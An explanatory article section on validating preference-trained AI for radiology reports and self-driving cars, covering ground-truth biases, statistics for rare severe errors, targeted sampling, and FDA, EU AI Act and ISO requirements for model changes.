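The AI system's view can be incomplete too, for instance when a van hides a cyclist from a car's cameras. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, split the resulting error in the learned reward into parts. More comparisons from people shrink one part but do not remove the part caused by wrong guesses about the hidden situation.

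Raters may also misjudge what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. A rater who imagines a perfect driver prefers the short road, but a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it steers imprecisely. In the paper's study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Raters of planned paths should therefore know how accurately the car follows its plans.

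### Evidence from outside the image

Checking for errors that experts share requires independent ground truth, which is evidence of what was there that doesn't depend on reading the same image. Each source of such evidence has its own bias.

| Source | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Whether tissue is cancerous | Doctors seldom biopsy what nobody noticed, and a needle can miss the tumour |
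| Follow-up scan | Whether a faint spot was real or grew | Some patients don't return, and some findings are new |
| Better sensor, such as CT for an X-ray or lidar for a camera | Whether an object was there | Patients who have a CT scan are often sicker than those who don't |
| Crash records | Whether driving led to harm | Many minor crashes go unreported, and near misses leave no record |

The bias in biopsies is a particular problem because experts decide who gets one. In the example with 1,000 nodules, suppose all are cancers and doctors biopsy only the 800 the panel found. The dataset would then contain only those 800 proven cancers, and the panel would appear to have missed none. If follow-up later reveals 100 of the other 200 cancers, the apparent miss rate would be 100 out of 900, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%.

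A person also has to interpret each biopsy. In a 2015 study by Elmore and colleagues, US pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched an expert panel's diagnosis about 75% of the time. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, which means abnormal cells that are not cancer. A biopsy is therefore much stronger evidence for some diagnoses than for others.

A second AI model reading the same X-ray is not independent ground truth either. Schwartz and colleagues' RadRef metric prompts a model with two questions, whether a finding is present and whether the chest is free of it, and combines the answers to guard against a model that outputs yes to everything. RadRef can also reveal a finding that both the draft and the reference report omit, but not a nodule that the model cannot detect.

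Independent evidence is usually too scarce to replace preferences, but a team can combine the two. If a biopsy or CT scan contradicts a draft on an important finding, the team can reject that draft before asking experts which of the remaining drafts they prefer. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgements based on the full situation, which are expensive to collect, with many cheaper ones based on a partial view.

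Judgements made with fuller information can also be used to measure how much the partial view matters. A team could take 400 X-rays from patients who had a CT scan on the same day, and ask radiologists to choose between two draft reports before and after seeing the CT. If they change their minds in 40 cases, about 10% of their preferences in this group depended on what the X-ray did not show. If the reward model scores the radiologists' original choice higher in most of those 40 cases, it has learned their shared errors. The result may not apply to healthier patients, who rarely have both scans.

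### Choices without a right answer

Many choices in medical reporting and driving have no correct answer apart from expert judgement. A biopsy can't settle whether a report should mention a harmless cyst or whether "possible pneumonia" is too cautious, and a sensor can't measure how long a car should wait behind a cyclist before overtaking. For such choices, critics of ground-truth testing have a good case that correctness means agreement with experts.

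Sun and colleagues give related practical reasons for testing driving metrics against human judgements. Drivers' own paths may be poor, simulators are imperfect, and it is often too expensive to test a metric by training cars on it and deploying them.

Most outputs mix facts and choices, and a team can test them separately. "There is an 8 mm nodule in the left lung" is true or false. "Repeat the scan in six months" is a choice, but it depends on facts such as how often nodules of that size turn out to be cancer. When a car overtakes a cyclist, the equivalent fact is how often cyclists get hurt at a given clearance. Experts should decide how much risk is acceptable, but their estimates of the risk can be wrong.

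### Counting errors that almost never happen

A study that finds no severe errors has not shown that the system makes none. If the true rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if reviewers find no severe errors in 300 cases, the true rate could be 1%, or 100 severe errors a year at a hospital that produces 10,000 reports annually. Each error found raises the number of cases needed to establish the same upper limit.

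| Severe errors found | Cases to show a rate below 1% | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

At one minute per report, 30,000 cases would take one radiologist 500 hours. The 30,000 figure assumes she notices every severe error. If she catches 80% of them, the team needs 37,500 clean cases. If some errors are invisible to every reader, the team needs independent evidence to find them, however many cases it reviews.

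The numbers are far larger for driving. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used a figure of roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the US. They calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and any major change to the software would raise doubts about whether the miles already driven still counted as evidence.

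### Looking for dangerous cases on purpose

Teams can find rare errors faster by testing on cases where an error would be dangerous. Suppose one X-ray in 2,000 shows a tension pneumothorax and the system misses 10% of them, so it makes this error once in 20,000 reports. A random sample of 3,000 X-rays will most likely contain no such error. If the team takes 100 X-rays with a tension pneumothorax from the archive, it can expect about ten misses. Multiplying the miss rate by the share of X-rays that show the condition gives the overall rate of this error.

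That calculation holds only if the archived cases are typical. A hospital's archive contains the cases its doctors recognised, which are probably easier than the ones they missed. The team should add missed cases that a later scan, complaint or autopsy revealed.

Targeted sampling is much better at finding errors than at proving that a system rarely makes them. Suppose 5% of a hospital's X-rays belong to a high-risk group, and a team tests 300 cases from that group and 300 others without finding a severe error. The true error rate in each group could still be as high as 1%, so weighting the two limits by group size gives an overall limit of 1%. With 600 randomly chosen cases, the limit would have been 0.5%. Targeted sampling also finds only the dangers that somebody thought to look for.

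Results from a targeted test set need adjusting before anyone applies them to ordinary traffic or patients. In Sun and colleagues' test set of difficult driving, 23.3% of the clips show failures. Suppose a scorer catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of reasonable clips. Then 78% of its flags would be correct on this test set, but only about 1% would be correct on roads where one clip in 1,000 shows a failure.

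### How averages hide severe errors

The same driving test shows that average accuracy can reveal little about failures. GPT-5.4, scoring the clips directly, classified 76.7% of them correctly at one threshold, but calling every clip reasonable would have been equally accurate. GPT-5.4's scores ranked a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one only 48.6% of the time, about as often as random scores would.

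Average preference has this weakness too. Suppose experts compare drafts from a tuned model and an untuned one on 1,000 cases and prefer the tuned model's draft in 600, but the tuned model makes five severe errors and the untuned model makes one. Even if experts reject all four additional bad drafts, the tuned model's win rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points, well within the 3-point margin of error.

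Severe errors can be given more weight, but the choice of weight can decide the result. The tuned model has 200 more wins than losses and four more severe errors, so tuning is worthwhile if one severe error cancels 20 wins but harmful if it cancels 100. The break-even weight is 50, and experts who already disagree about which errors are significant are unlikely to agree on whether the weight should be above or below that. A team should therefore report the break-even weight and the number of severe errors, so that the hospital can see what it would be accepting. It should also set a limit on severe errors that applies regardless of the number of wins.

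### What regulators and standards accept

US and EU rules for medical AI and the main international standards for automated driving apply to the finished system, and the reward model is only one of the tools used to build it. Expert judgement can supply part of the evidence that the system is safe, but a reward model's agreement with experts is not enough under any of these rules or standards.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the most detailed advice on ground truth. Its guidance on clinical studies of programs that detect abnormalities in medical images allows reference standards such as a biopsy, a follow-up examination, another device's output or the interpretation of reviewing clinicians. An expert panel can therefore provide the answers for a test, but the manufacturer has to justify the method used to reach them. In 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency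 also asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in their reference standard. The final version is on the FDA's B-list of guidance it will publish if resources allow.

Report-writing systems raise harder questions because they can produce endlessly varied outputs. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is explicitly neither guidance nor policy. It outlines an approach modelled loosely on how clinicians qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), possible comparators include the consensus of a clinician panel and the performance of a median clinician.

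If the panel's consensus is treated as the truth, a device is marked wrong for each real nodule that the panel missed. Comparing the device with a median clinician avoids this problem, provided that biopsies or later scans determine which of the two was right.

The proposed evidence would also depend on risk. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), risk rises with how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But the FDA has not specified how much testing each level of risk would require, and Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) notes that sample sizes are still unresolved. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 public comments with competing advice.

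The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The rarity of some errors partly supports this idea, since a large hospital network can reach 30,000 reports far sooner than a reader study can. But monitoring counts only the errors that somebody discovers. If radiologists accept a draft that omits a tumour, the hospital will record it as a success until the patient returns.

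This debate will soon affect real products. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The designation speeds up a device's development and review but is not an approval.

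The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must declare that accuracy and test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Their data must also be as free of errors as possible, which seems to count against labels that repeat a panel's missed nodules. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require biopsies or any other particular source of truth. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026, and cars come under separate vehicle-safety law.

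ISO 21448 covers driving hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They set their own acceptance criteria and then validation targets, which might be a number of hours driven without dangerous behaviour. Expert ratings of recorded scenes can help with known situations but provide little evidence about unrecorded ones.

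ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. Developers must define safety requirements, show that their data suit those requirements, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the system is safe. High agreement with expert drivers could be part of that argument, but developers would still have to explain why those drivers' judgements are a good guide to safety and how the system behaves when they are not.

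### When the model changes

Retuning a model on new preferences can introduce new errors, so earlier evidence may no longer apply. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which the manufacturer sets out the planned changes in advance, along with how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

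Checks under discussion for generative systems include repeating benchmarks against preset thresholds, having clinicians review samples and watching for gradual changes in performance, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Many devices will run on another company's general-purpose model, so manufacturers may also need to detect changes they did not make. Covington reports that the FDA asks how contracts and technical controls could help them do this.

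The EU makes a similar distinction. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. Under the two driving standards, developers have to identify which parts of their safety case a change affects and renew the evidence for those parts.

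A manufacturer is more likely to pass a fixed threshold if it can make repeated attempts. Suppose a plan requires 300 new cases without a severe error, and every retuned version has a true severe-error rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries 20 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, even with new cases each time. A change plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one, and the manufacturer should report the versions that failed.
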